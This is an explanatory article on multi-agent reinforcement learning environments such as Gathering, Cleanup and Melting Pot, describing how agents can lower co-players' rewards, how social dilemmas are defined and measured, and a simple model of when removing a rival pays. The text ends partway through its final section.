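# Shared multi-agent environments where one agent's actions cut others' rewards

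## What are these environments, and how can one agent cut another's reward in them?

A shared multi-agent environment is a simulated world in which several artificial agents act at the same time and each collects its own reward. Most of those researchers use to study conflict look like simple video games, in which a handful of agents move over a grid and score points for picking up apples, coins or berries. The rules don't require agents to fight, but they give each agent some way to lower what the others earn, by removing a rival from play, picking all the fruit in a shared orchard, blocking a doorway or imposing a fine.

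These games grew out of the study of social dilemmas, situations in which each party does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse when all of them do. In the textbook case, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real dilemmas stretch over time. A fishing fleet, for example, defects through months of small decisions about where to sail and how much to catch. The games they proposed instead included Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can shoot at each other.

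More such games followed, many of them from the same laboratory, DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a public test suite of 21 of them. The second version, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), has more than 50. Researchers still use the suite. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, reports results on one of its mining games. In Melting Pot, a substrate is a game without its players (the map, the objects and the physics). A scenario is a substrate with a fixed set of unfamiliar co-players, used only for testing.

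### The Markov game

Each of these environments is a Markov game. Its state includes where each agent stands, which apples are ripe, and how long an agent in time-out still has to wait. At each step, every agent observes part of the state, and all the agents choose their actions at the same time. The next state depends on their joint action and usually on chance, and each agent receives its own reward.

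In notation close to that of Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a game with $N$ players has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and an observation function $O(s,i)$, which gives player $i$'s view of state $s$. Each player has a set of actions, $\mathcal{A}^1$ to $\mathcal{A}^N$. A transition function $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,\vec{a})$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the players take the joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$. A reward function $r^i(s,\vec{a})$ gives player $i$ its reward. Note that the whole joint action appears in it, so player $i$'s reward can depend on what player $j$ does. A policy $\pi^i$ is the agent's rule for choosing: it maps an observation to a probability for each action. (In Melting Pot the policy can draw on the agent's whole history of observations and actions.)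 The agent's aim is to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$V^i=\mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0+\gamma r^i_1+\gamma^2 r^i_2+\dots\right],$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward that player $i$ receives at step $t$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the element of chance in the world and in everyone's policies. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Both 2017 papers set it to 0.99 by default. At that rate an apple 25 steps away is worth 78% of an apple now, and an apple 100 steps away 37%. Discounting weighs on aggression in particular, because shooting a rival costs time now and yields extra apples only afterwards.

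### Learning among other learners

The agents start with no policy worth the name and learn one by trial and error, each on its own. In Gathering, each agent has a neural network that estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Mostly the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it acts at random, always at the start of training and a tenth of the time at the end. It then corrects its estimates against stored experience. The target for each correction is

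$$y=r_i+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b),$$

the reward that the action brought plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the situation $s'$ that followed. The old estimate moves part of the way towards $y$. The only reward in the formula is $r_i$, the agent's own. There is no term for anyone else's reward and no model of what anyone else is after. Each agent treats the others as part of the world, on a par with the walls and the apples. This is independent reinforcement learning.

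Treating co-players as part of the environment is a simplification, and slightly inaccurate, because co-players learn and so each agent's environment keeps changing. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks an assumption on which the learning algorithm rests. Leibo and colleagues describe independence as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents never reason about one another's learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, train selfish agents in the same way and point out that if the two policies converge, they form an equilibrium, up to approximation error, meaning that neither agent can earn more by changing its policy alone.

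This kind of agent assigns a value to firing at a co-player, as it does to any other action. If more apples tend to follow a shot than a step forward, the value of shooting goes up. The agent can learn to shoot without any malice, and it learns to spare a co-player only if doing so increases its own reward.

An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, the agent receives a small colour picture of the grid, covering 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, in which it appears blue and its rival red. It can't see behind itself. It has eight actions: step forward, back, left or right, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. Suppose the rival is straight ahead, an apple lies two squares to the left, and the agent fires. Both agents choose their actions at the same time, so the rival may step aside and the beam may miss. If the beam connects, the rival has one hit against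 it, but neither agent's score changes. Either way, the agent that fired is no closer to the apple.

In other games, the agent's view differs mainly in its dimensions. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, it reaches 20 squares ahead. In most Melting Pot substrates, it is a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of the agent, one behind and five columns to either side.

### Four channels of harm

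Gathering has the simplest form of removal. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a set number of frames after a player eats it. A player hit twice by the beam is out of the game for a set number of frames. Tagging doesn't directly change either player's reward, but the victim misses the apples it would have eaten while out, and the attacker gains only by eating those apples itself. Experimenters can vary both delays, for example to make apples scarcer or keep tagged players out longer.

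In the commons game, agents can reduce one another's reward through depletion, without using the beam. The apples are a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep others from using them and each use leaves less for everyone. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within a radius of two squares. It is 0.1 per step with more than four neighbours, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. The average wait therefore rises from 10 steps in a dense patch to 100 in a sparse one, and a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends. An agent that picks one of the last apples gets the full point, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for every agent nearby, including the one that picked it.

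An agent can also run down a shared supply by leaving a job undone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a game called Cleanup to study this. Waste collects in a body of water, and as it builds up, apples grow more slowly in a field some distance away. When waste covers 40% of the water, it stops accumulating and no apples grow. Every episode starts at that level, so an agent has to leave the field and clean before any agent can eat. An agent that stays in the field and leaves the cleaning to others eats from a supply it does nothing to maintain, though it takes nothing from them directly.

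Exclusion leaves the resource intact and changes who can get at it. In Melting Pot's Territory substrates, agents claim sections of wall by painting them in their own colour. If nobody paints over a section for 25 steps, the paint dries, and from then on the section gives only its owner 1 point with probability 0.01 per step, or about 10 points over 1,000 steps. To challenge the claim, a rival can paint over the section, destroy it permanently by shooting it twice, or shoot the owner twice, which removes the owner for the rest of the episode and cancels all its claims.

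An agent can claim territory that the rules don't assign to anyone. Commons Harvest: Closed, Melting Pot's walled version of the commons game, has rooms full of apples that a single player can defend. An agent can keep a room to itself by standing inside and shooting whoever comes through the entrance, so exclusion in this game depends on removing intruders. In a related substrate, Commons Harvest: Partnership, defending the orchard takes two players.

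Direct deduction is the simplest channel to describe. In Coins, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, two players move around a room where coins appear in either player's colour with equal probability. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The version in *D3C* (2020) uses a 5×5 grid that both players can see in full, and lasts 500 steps.

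In Coins, if both players grab every coin they can and each gets half, each earns an average of half a point per coin that appears. Each also loses half a point, because a quarter of all coins are in its colour but taken by the other player, at a penalty of 2 points each. The net is zero, which is consistent with the scores around zero that Agapiou and colleagues report when both players defect. If both take only their own colour, each earns half a point per coin. If only one player grabs, and it gets half of the other's coins, it earns three quarters of a point per coin while the other loses a quarter. A player can therefore gain by grabbing, but when both grab, both earn less than if both had kept to their own colour.

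Hughes and colleagues give each agent a fining beam in Cleanup and in Harvest, their version of the commons game. A hit deducts 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that fired, while a miss deducts nothing. An apple is worth 1 point, so a single hit cancels the reward from fifty apples.

Deduction also differs from the other channels in the formalism. A fine or a stolen coin immediately lowers the victim's reward through its reward function $r^i$. Removal, depletion and exclusion act through the transition function $\mathcal{T}$, by putting the victim in a state from which it will earn less. This affects learning because an agent that loses 50 points gets an immediate signal, while an agent in an orchard that is running out of apples only finds them harder to collect.

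### One name, several rulebooks

Two papers that mention "Clean Up" may use different versions of the game. In the 2018 original, five agents can fine one another. Agapiou and colleagues credit the game to Hughes and colleagues, but their own version has seven players and a beam that removes its target from play for 50 steps.

Whether the beam imposes a fine or a time-out changes an attacker's incentives. A time-out removes the target from the orchard and leaves its share of the apples for others, while a fined target loses reward but can keep picking. An agent that wants more apples therefore has a reason to use the time-out beam but no direct reason to use the fine. In earlier laboratory experiments, human participants could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues chose a time-out instead, arguing that it is more realistic because it acts inside the game and not just on the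 scores. A year later, Hughes and colleagues, who included some of the same people, went back to fines. Neither choice is wrong, but a result about how often agents "zap" each other means little unless the reader knows which beam they had.

The commons games vary as widely in how fast apples return. In the densest patches, an apple takes an average of 10 steps to return in the 2017 game, 20 in Harvest and 40 in Melting Pot. With only one neighbouring apple left, the averages are 100, 200 and 1,000 steps, so a Melting Pot patch down to its last two apples is effectively finished. Software ports add further variation. In meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, a reimplementation for PettingZoo (a common programming interface for multi-agent learning), a hit frees very little because it removes a player for only 4 frames, compared with 25 in the 2017 game.

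The rules of Territory have changed between releases. In the first Melting Pot paper, a claim took 100 steps to become active, and a player hit by the beam was removed permanently. The second version cut the delay to 25 steps and required two hits to remove a player. In meltingpot-pz's *Territory*, the first hit freezes the player. In Allelopathic Harvest, a sixteen-player berry game, the weapon's first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and marks it, and a second hit within 50 steps removes the player for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

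### What the attacker gets out of it

The channel describes how the damage reaches the victim. Harms that share a channel can still be quite different in what the agent causing them gets in return.

Often the harm is a by-product of taking resources. An agent that strips a patch in the commons game, or picks up the other player's coin, gains what it takes and would do the same if the co-player lost nothing. Harm can also be a way to get more resources later. In Gathering, tagging another player earns no points, and its only use is to leave more apples for the attacker. In Melting Pot's Predator-Prey substrates, predators get no reward for eating other predators, but doing so removes a competitor for the prey.

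An agent can also harm others without gaining any resources. In Externality Mushrooms, an agent that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 points and destroys each red mushroom on the map with probability 0.25. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, so destroying them removes reward that other agents, or the eater itself, might have collected. A starker case is Take apples, a small game from Hughes and colleagues. Two players sit in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many apples. The player on the right has a button that deletes every apple the left player has not yet collected, but pressing it does not give the right player any apples.

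These categories sometimes overlap. Fining a co-player earns no apples directly, but if it teaches them to stop stripping the orchard, the agent that gave up reward to impose the fine may collect more apples later. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents can use the beam in Allelopathic Harvest either to punish others or to compete for berries. Some of the test opponents in Coins have a "spiteful" phase of 50 or 75 steps, triggered by the other player's grabbing, in which they go after that player's coins first. They still collect 1 point for each, but they pass up coins of their own. Designers built this behaviour in rather than having it emerge from selfish learning.

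The table compares the direct losses and gains. "Aiming" means the steps an agent spends chasing and shooting when it could be gathering.

| Environment | Players | Channel of harm | Cost to the agent that causes it | What that agent can gain | Rules from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 2 | Removal for a set time after two hits | Aiming | The rival's apples during the time-out | Leibo and colleagues |
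| Commons game | 12 | Depletion; removal for 25 steps | Slower regrowth for itself too; aiming | 1 per apple; fewer competitors | Perolat and colleagues |
| Harvest | 5 | Depletion; fine of 50 | Slower regrowth for itself too; 1 per hit | 1 per apple; nothing directly from a fine | Hughes and colleagues |
| Cleanup (2018) | 5 | Neglect of cleaning; fine of 50 | Fewer apples later; 1 per hit | More time among the apples; nothing directly from a fine | Hughes and colleagues |
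| Clean Up (Melting Pot) | 7 | Neglect of cleaning; removal for 50 steps | Fewer apples later; aiming | More time among the apples; fewer competitors | Agapiou and colleagues |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 7 | Exclusion from a room, backed by removal | Time on guard | An orchard to itself | Agapiou and colleagues |
| Territory | 5 or 9 | Exclusion by claims; permanent removal after two hits | Painting and aiming | About 1 point per 100 steps for each wall section | Agapiou and colleagues |
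| Coins | 2 | Deduction of 2 | Nothing at once | 1 per coin | Agapiou and colleagues |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Freezing, then removal and deduction of 10 | Aiming; 4 steps before the next shot | Contested berries, worth 1 or 2 each | Agapiou and colleagues |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Destruction of others' food | 0.1 per orange mushroom | Nothing | Agapiou and colleagues |
| Take apples | 2 | Destruction of the other's apples | The time it takes to press a button | Nothing | Hughes and colleagues |

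### Absolute and relative payoff

Whether any of this pays depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. The absolute payoff of agent $i$ is its own return, $R_i$. Its relative payoff is its return compared with its co-players', for instance with their average:

$$D_i = R_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Suppose an attack costs the attacker $c$, brings it extra resources worth $g$, takes $L$ from one co-player and leaves everyone else as they were. In absolute terms it pays when $g>c$. In relative terms it changes $D_i$ by

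$$g-c+\frac{L}{N-1},$$

so the victim's loss now counts as a gain. The fining beam shows how far apart the answers can be. With $g=0$, $c=1$ and $L=50$, a hit leaves the attacker 1 point worse off. In a group of five the same hit improves its relative position by $-1+50/4=11.5$ points. Taking the other player's coin in Coins is worth 1 in absolute terms and 3 in relative ones.

Relative payoff also makes the game zero-sum. The sum of $D_i$ over all agents is always zero, so no outcome can be better for everyone. When all agents gain equally from leaving an orchard to regrow, or from taking only their own coins, those gains don't change any agent's $D_i$.

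The assumption that third parties are unaffected often fails. When one of twelve agents in the commons game goes into time-out, any of the other eleven can eat the apples it would have eaten. The attacker may get only a small part of $g$, and the ten bystanders also gain. Larger groups therefore weaken the case for removal on either measure.

Take apples separates the two measures cleanly, because the button cannot add to the score of the agent that presses it. Say the left room holds 20 apples and the right room 10. Pressing at the outset leaves the right-hand player with the same 10 apples and turns a deficit of 10 into a lead of 10. Hughes and colleagues predicted that a selfish agent would never press, and the agents they trained on their own apples alone bore that out. Agents of another type did press. Their reward included a penalty for earning less than the other player, which in a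 game for two has the form

$$-\alpha\max(r_{\text{other}}-r_{\text{own}},\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its weight. The team offers this penalty as a crude model of envy. Envy in this sense is narrower than a concern for relative payoff. The penalty falls to zero once the agent has drawn level, so an envious agent has a reason to harm co-players who are ahead of it and none to harm those behind. An agent that maximises $D_i$ has a reason to harm both.

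## How do researchers tell whether harming a co-player pays?

In Take apples, anyone can tell from the rules who gains when a player presses the button. In Gathering, what an agent loses by shooting and how many apples it gains depend on how well both agents move, aim and dodge, so researchers have to train agents, let them play and compare their returns. They take the terms for that comparison from the theory of one-shot games.

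### Greed and fear

Suppose two players each choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each gets the reward $R$. If both defect, each gets the punishment $P$. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,$$

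and at least one of two further inequalities holds:

$$T>R\ \text{(greed)},\qquad P>S\ \text{(fear)}.$$

Under the first two inequalities, mutual cooperation gives a player a higher payoff than either mutual defection or cooperating with a defector. The third excludes games in which two players would earn more by taking turns to exploit each other. The last pair gives players a reason to defect. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, $T-R$, and fear is the gain from defecting against a defector, $P-S$. Both terms refer only to these differences in payoff, not to feelings, as they do in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations.

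The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but when both defect, either would have done better by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, the only motive is fear. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and each has a reason to hunt smaller game only if the other might do so.

### From single moves to whole policies

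None of the eight actions in Gathering amounts to defecting. An agent may fire once at random and spend the rest of the episode picking apples. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the two labels to policies. Let $V_1^{\pi,\pi'}$ be the first player's expected discounted return when it follows policy $\pi$ and its co-player follows $\pi'$. With a cooperative policy $\pi^C$ and a defecting policy $\pi^D$, the four payoffs become

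$$R=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C},\quad P=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D},\quad S=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D},\quad T=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}.$$

To estimate the payoffs for cooperating and defecting, experimenters first train agents under different conditions, so that some become more aggressive than others. They then choose a measure of behaviour and two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and those above the upper one count as defecting. For Gathering, the measure is how often an agent fires, divided by the time during which both agents are in play. Finally, the experimenters draw policies from each group, play them against each other for an episode, enter the returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeat until the averages settle. If the resulting empirical payoff matrix satisfies the social dilemma inequalities for some starting state, the Markov game is a sequential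 social dilemma.

In Gathering itself, the team sorted the policies more roughly, classing those trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperative and those trained with scarce apples and long time-outs as defecting.

The matrix below uses invented numbers for a game like Gathering. Each entry is the average number of apples an agent collects per episode.

| | Rival is peaceful | Rival is aggressive |
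|---|---|---|
| **Agent is peaceful** | 30 ($R$) | 14 ($S$) |
| **Agent is aggressive** | 38 ($T$) | 20 ($P$) |

Greed is $38-30=8$ and fear is $20-14=6$, so an agent gets more apples by being aggressive whether or not its rival is. If both are aggressive, they get 20 apples each instead of the 30 they would get if neither were. The remaining inequalities also hold, since $2\times30=60$ is more than $38+14=52$, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

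Now suppose apples grow back so fast that removing a peaceful rival doesn't help the attacker collect more. The attacker still loses time aiming, so $T$ might fall to 28. Greed is then $-2$, and an agent has a reason to attack only if it expects to be attacked.

If $T$ instead rises to 48, aggression becomes even more rewarding, but the game is no longer a social dilemma because two agents that took turns as attacker and victim would average 31 apples, more than they get from peace. A game can therefore reward harm without being a social dilemma. The greed and fear inequalities are used to check whether an agent gains by harming its co-player, while the others concern how much the pair loses through defection.

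Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a Stag Hunt on a 5×5 grid and measured its payoffs in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Two agents that reach the stag together earn 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. In one variant, the agents and the stag start from fixed squares and the stag moves at random. Over 5,000 episodes of this variant, the first player averaged $R=15.29$, $S=0.49$, $T=2.02$ and $P=1.98$. Greed ($T-R$) is $-13.27$ and fear ($P-S$) is 1.49, so an agent gains by leaving the hunt only when its partner leaves too, and the gain is small.

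### Many players

With twelve players choosing between two policies, a full payoff table would need $2^{12}=4{,}096$ cells. Perolat et al. and Hughes et al. use a simpler picture that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) starts with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, though they would all have worn them if a rule had required it. Schelling assumed that everyone is in the same position, so a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many others choose each way. The payoffs can then be drawn as two curves, one for cooperating and one for defecting, both plotted against the number of co-players who cooperate.

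Here is an invented example with five players. The entries are again apples per episode.

| Peaceful co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return if peaceful** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| **Return if aggressive** | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

Aggression is the dominant choice because its return is higher in every column, whatever the other players do. On the diagram, the aggressive curve lies above the peaceful one everywhere. The only equilibrium is at the far left, where all five players are aggressive and earn 10 each. If one player alone switched to peaceful play, its return would drop to 4.

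The group does best when the average reward across all five players is highest. With no peaceful players the average is 10, and it rises by 2 with each player that turns peaceful, up to 18 when four are peaceful. At that point the four earn 16 each and the aggressor earns 26. If the fifth player also turns peaceful, the average falls to 17, so the group in this example does best with exactly one aggressor. Schelling also asks how many players would have to agree to hold back before they gain from it, even if nobody else joins. Here it takes three, who would earn 12 each instead of the 10 they get when everyone attacks. The other two would earn 22 each.

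When the curves cross, neither choice is dominant. If aggression is better only when few co-players are peaceful, as in Stag Hunt, universal peace and universal aggression are both equilibria. If aggression is better only when many are peaceful, as in Chicken, the group settles at a mix of peace and aggression.

Hughes and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write $C(x)$ and $D(x)$ for the returns from cooperating and defecting when $x$ co-players cooperate. A game with $N$ players is a sequential social dilemma if

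$$C(N-1)>D(0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad C(N-1)>C(0),$$

and if it has fear, greed or both. Fear means that $D(x)>C(x)$ when $x$ is small enough, and greed means that the same holds when $x$ is large enough. (The original formulas count all cooperators, not just co-players, and so include the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. Counting co-players avoids that slip.) The invented group qualifies, with fear of 6 and greed of 9. Note that the definition has no counterpart to $2R>T+S$, so a group that does best with an aggressor in its midst can still be in a social dilemma. Researchers also apply the framework to language models, as *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) does with a game of shared resources.

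### Measuring what happens to the group

Suppose an agent's return rises from 30 to 35 during training. It may have learned to leave some apples so that more grow back, which also raised its co-player's return from 30 to 35. Or it may have learned to shoot its co-player, whose return fell to 10. The agent's own return is the same in both cases. A return can also fall because the agents have become skilled enough at picking apples to strip the orchard. For these reasons, Perolat and colleagues call one agent's return a poor guide to the group, and they track four other quantities.

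Let an episode last $H$ steps and let $R_i$ be the undiscounted return of agent $i$. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

$$\text{Efficiency}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\right].$$

Perolat and colleagues describe it in words as an average over players, but their formula divides by the length of the episode.

Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

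$$\text{Equality}=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}.$$

The equality score is 1 when all agents have the same return and $1/N$ when one agent has everything. Two agents with 30 and 10 apples score 0.75. The formula works only if no return is negative and the total is above zero. It gives no usable number in Coins when both agents grab every coin they can, because their combined return is about zero.

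Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$\text{Sustainability}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i\right],$$

where $t_i$ is the mean time step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. If a group eats steadily through an episode of 1,000 steps, it scores about 500. If it strips the orchard at a steady rate in the first 200 steps, it scores about 100.

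Peace is the average number of agents in play:

$$\text{Peace}=N-\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}I_{i,t}\right],$$

where $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. When each of twelve agents spends 100 of 1,000 steps in time-out, peace is 10.8. The measure registers removal and nothing else. Agents that fine one another all day, or starve one another by overharvesting, still score a perfect 12. Hughes and colleagues, whose beam imposes fines, left peace out and for Cleanup counted the squares of waste that agents cleared.

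### Weak points in the method

Firing a beam is a proxy for harm. The measure for Gathering counts every shot, even misses, although a player is removed only after two hits. Removing a co-player doesn't always hurt the group either. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues saw efficiency rise as peace fell, because agents in time-out were not eating. An agent that never fires can also do great damage by picking the last apple in a patch.

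The thresholds are a second weakness. Aggression is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide where cooperation ends, and policies between the two thresholds get no label at all. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, avoid labels by changing the rewards. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own return and splits the rest equally among its co-players, so that it now maximises

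$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The researchers start from selfishly trained agents and lower $s$ in steps. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which the group earns about as much as agents trained on the group's total reward. A lower level means a stronger incentive to act selfishly.

This can be checked in Coins, where taking the other player's coin earns the taker 1 and usually deducts 2 from the other player. Taking it therefore changes $R_i'$ by $s-2(1-s)$, which is zero at $s=2/3$ and positive above it. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents at a range of shares in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several Melting Pot games. The mean return in Coins was 39 with no sharing, 93 at $s=4/5$ and 162 at $s=2/3$, and it barely rose with further sharing, which is close to what the arithmetic predicts.

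The approach still depends on what agents manage to learn. In Clean Up, the group earned 1,780 when each agent gave a co-player's reward half the weight of its own, but only 970 when it weighted them equally. Equal weighting should favour cooperation most, but it also makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions earned the reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that this difficulty held the group back.

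The most serious problem, I would say for any of these tools, is the choice of policies.

A matrix compares only the policies that the experimenters happened to find, and its equilibrium holds only among those. In the grid Stag Hunt, ordinary training in the variants with the lowest rewards produced almost only agents that foraged for plants, even after a search over training settings and twelve times as many training rounds. Yasir and colleagues obtained hunters only by first removing the reward for plants and then restoring it. Without this step, they would have had no cooperative policies to put in the matrix. Researchers also cannot predict from a matrix what agents will learn, since these agents kept foraging although hunting together earned several times the reward.

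Researchers obtain cooperators and defectors in different ways. Hughes and colleagues alter the game. In Harvest they stop some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they remove some agents' ability to clean and give the others a small group reward. Guo and colleagues draw cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and defectors from agents trained on their individual rewards.

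The choice can change whether harming a co-player appears to benefit an agent. In the payoffs worked out earlier for Coins, greed and fear are each 0.25 points per coin. But Guo and colleagues' diagram for Coins shows fear without greed, meaning that their agents did better against a cooperator by cooperating than by defecting. Perhaps this is because agents trained on a common reward are better at collecting coins. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) barred cooperators from taking the other player's coins, and in their variants of the game, agents did better against a cooperator by defecting.

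More players make the problem worse. In a published review of Hughes and colleagues' work for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer pointed out that the space of strategies grows exponentially with the number of players, and doubted that anyone had explored it systematically. A diagram with two curves also leaves out any policy beyond the two it plots, such as shooting only at agents that shoot first.

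### Unequal players

Both the matrix and the Schelling diagram assume that players are interchangeable. Demir and colleagues drop that assumption by giving each agent its own four payoffs, $R_i$, $P_i$, $S_i$ and $T_i$, and drawing separate curves for each type of agent. A dilemma is asymmetric if any of these payoffs differs between agents.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. Payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign.

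| | $T$ | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First offender** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **Repeat offender** | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 |

Greed and fear both equal 1 for each prisoner, so the two prisoners face the same incentives. But the repeat offender serves five years even after successfully betraying the other prisoner, while the other serves only three. The sentences alone would make the betrayer look like the victim. Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's payoffs to its own range, from 0 for $S_i$ to 1 for $T_i$. Both prisoners then have payoffs of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

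The difference between counting hits and measuring peace matters once agents respond to one another's rewards. In a version of Harvest with a time-out beam, Demir and colleagues gave five agents 0.5 points per apple and five others 1.5, and trained them all with a bonus for keeping their rewards close to the group's average. Both types hit others equally often, but the high earners spent more time in time-out. The low earners had evidently been aiming at them, since that narrowed the reward gap. Only measuring peace (time spent out of time-out) separately for each type revealed this. When the agents compared rescaled rewards, the gap in peace disappeared. The revised training also weighted the two types differently and restricted what agents knew about distant co-players, so rescaling may not be the only cause.

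Agents can also be unequal when every coin is worth the same to both. In another variant of Coins, whenever one particular player takes its rival's coin, only coins of that player's own colour appear for the next 25 steps. The rival then takes those coins. Among purely selfish learners, the player subject to this rule ended up with the lower return, although each rival coin it took still earned it a point immediately.

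The asymmetric definition still requires the inequalities to hold for every agent. The game Take apples does not meet this definition because only one of the two players has a button to press. For games like this, researchers have to work out the gain from harm separately for each player.

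## When does knocking out a rival pay?

Tagging earns no points in Gathering, so an attack raises an agent's score only if the extra apples it picks while its rival is out exceed those it misses while chasing and aiming. The model below uses simple arithmetic to predict when that happens. It is deliberately crude and comes from none of the papers on these games, but its predictions can be compared with the experiments.

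### Two agents and a fixed supply

Suppose apples appear at a steady rate of $s$ per step, and two equally skilled agents share them. Because agents have to walk to each apple, neither can pick more than $h$ per step. Apples that nobody picks go to waste. While both agents are in play, each gets $\min(h,s/2)$. Once one of them is out, the other gets $\min(h,s)$. Each step of the rival's absence is therefore worth

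$$g(s)=\min(h,s)-\min(h,s/2).$$

If $s$ is at most $h$, one agent can pick the whole supply, and the attacker gains the rival's entire share, $s/2$. If $s$ is $2h$ or more, both agents already pick as fast as they can walk, and the attacker gains nothing. In between, the gain is $h-s/2$, which shrinks as apples become more plentiful.

An attempt at removal takes $c$ steps, succeeds with probability $q$ and puts the rival out for $N$ steps. (In Gathering, a successful attempt means landing both hits.) The attack pays when

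$$qN\,g(s)>c\,\min(h,s/2).$$

This example uses $h=1$, $N=25$, $c=5$ and $q=0.5$. When apples are scarce, at $s=0.4$, each agent normally gets 0.2 apples per step. Removing the rival adds another 0.2 per step, so an agent that attempts it gains $0.5\times25\times0.2=2.5$ apples on average and gives up $5\times0.2=1$. When apples are plentiful, at $s=1.9$, removal adds only 0.05 per step, so the agent gains about 0.6 apples on average and gives up 4.75.

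| Apples per step ($s$) | Each agent's share in peace | Expected gain from an attempt | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.25 | +0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.00 | +1.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 2.50 | +3.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | 3.75 | 3.50 | +0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 4.75 | −4.13 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

The attack breaks even at $s=2h\,qN/(qN+c)$, which is about 1.43 here. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the supply relative to the agents' picking speed, so an orchard that is plentiful for slow agents can be scarce for fast ones.

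When $s<h$, greater scarcity doesn't make the attack more attractive. Gain and cost shrink in proportion, so $s$ cancels out of the inequality and the attack pays when $qN>c$. The net profit is largest at $s=h$, where one agent can just keep up with the whole supply.

Gathering differs from the model in a few ways. If apples grow in $K$ places and each takes $N_{\text{apple}}$ steps to refill, the supply can't exceed $K/N_{\text{apple}}$ apples per step. Ripe apples also stay on the map until someone picks them, so some may still be there after an agent stops to aim. And since two agents sometimes head for the same apple, a rival can be slightly in the way even when there is plenty for both.

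### When the rival shoots back

So far the rival has been a passive target, but in Gathering it can fire a beam too. Suppose an aggressive agent attacks whenever its rival is in play and gathers only while the rival is out. With the numbers above, it needs $c/q=10$ steps on average to knock the rival out. Against a peaceful agent, the average cycle is therefore 35 steps. The victim has the apples to itself for 10 of those steps, and the attacker has them for the other 25.

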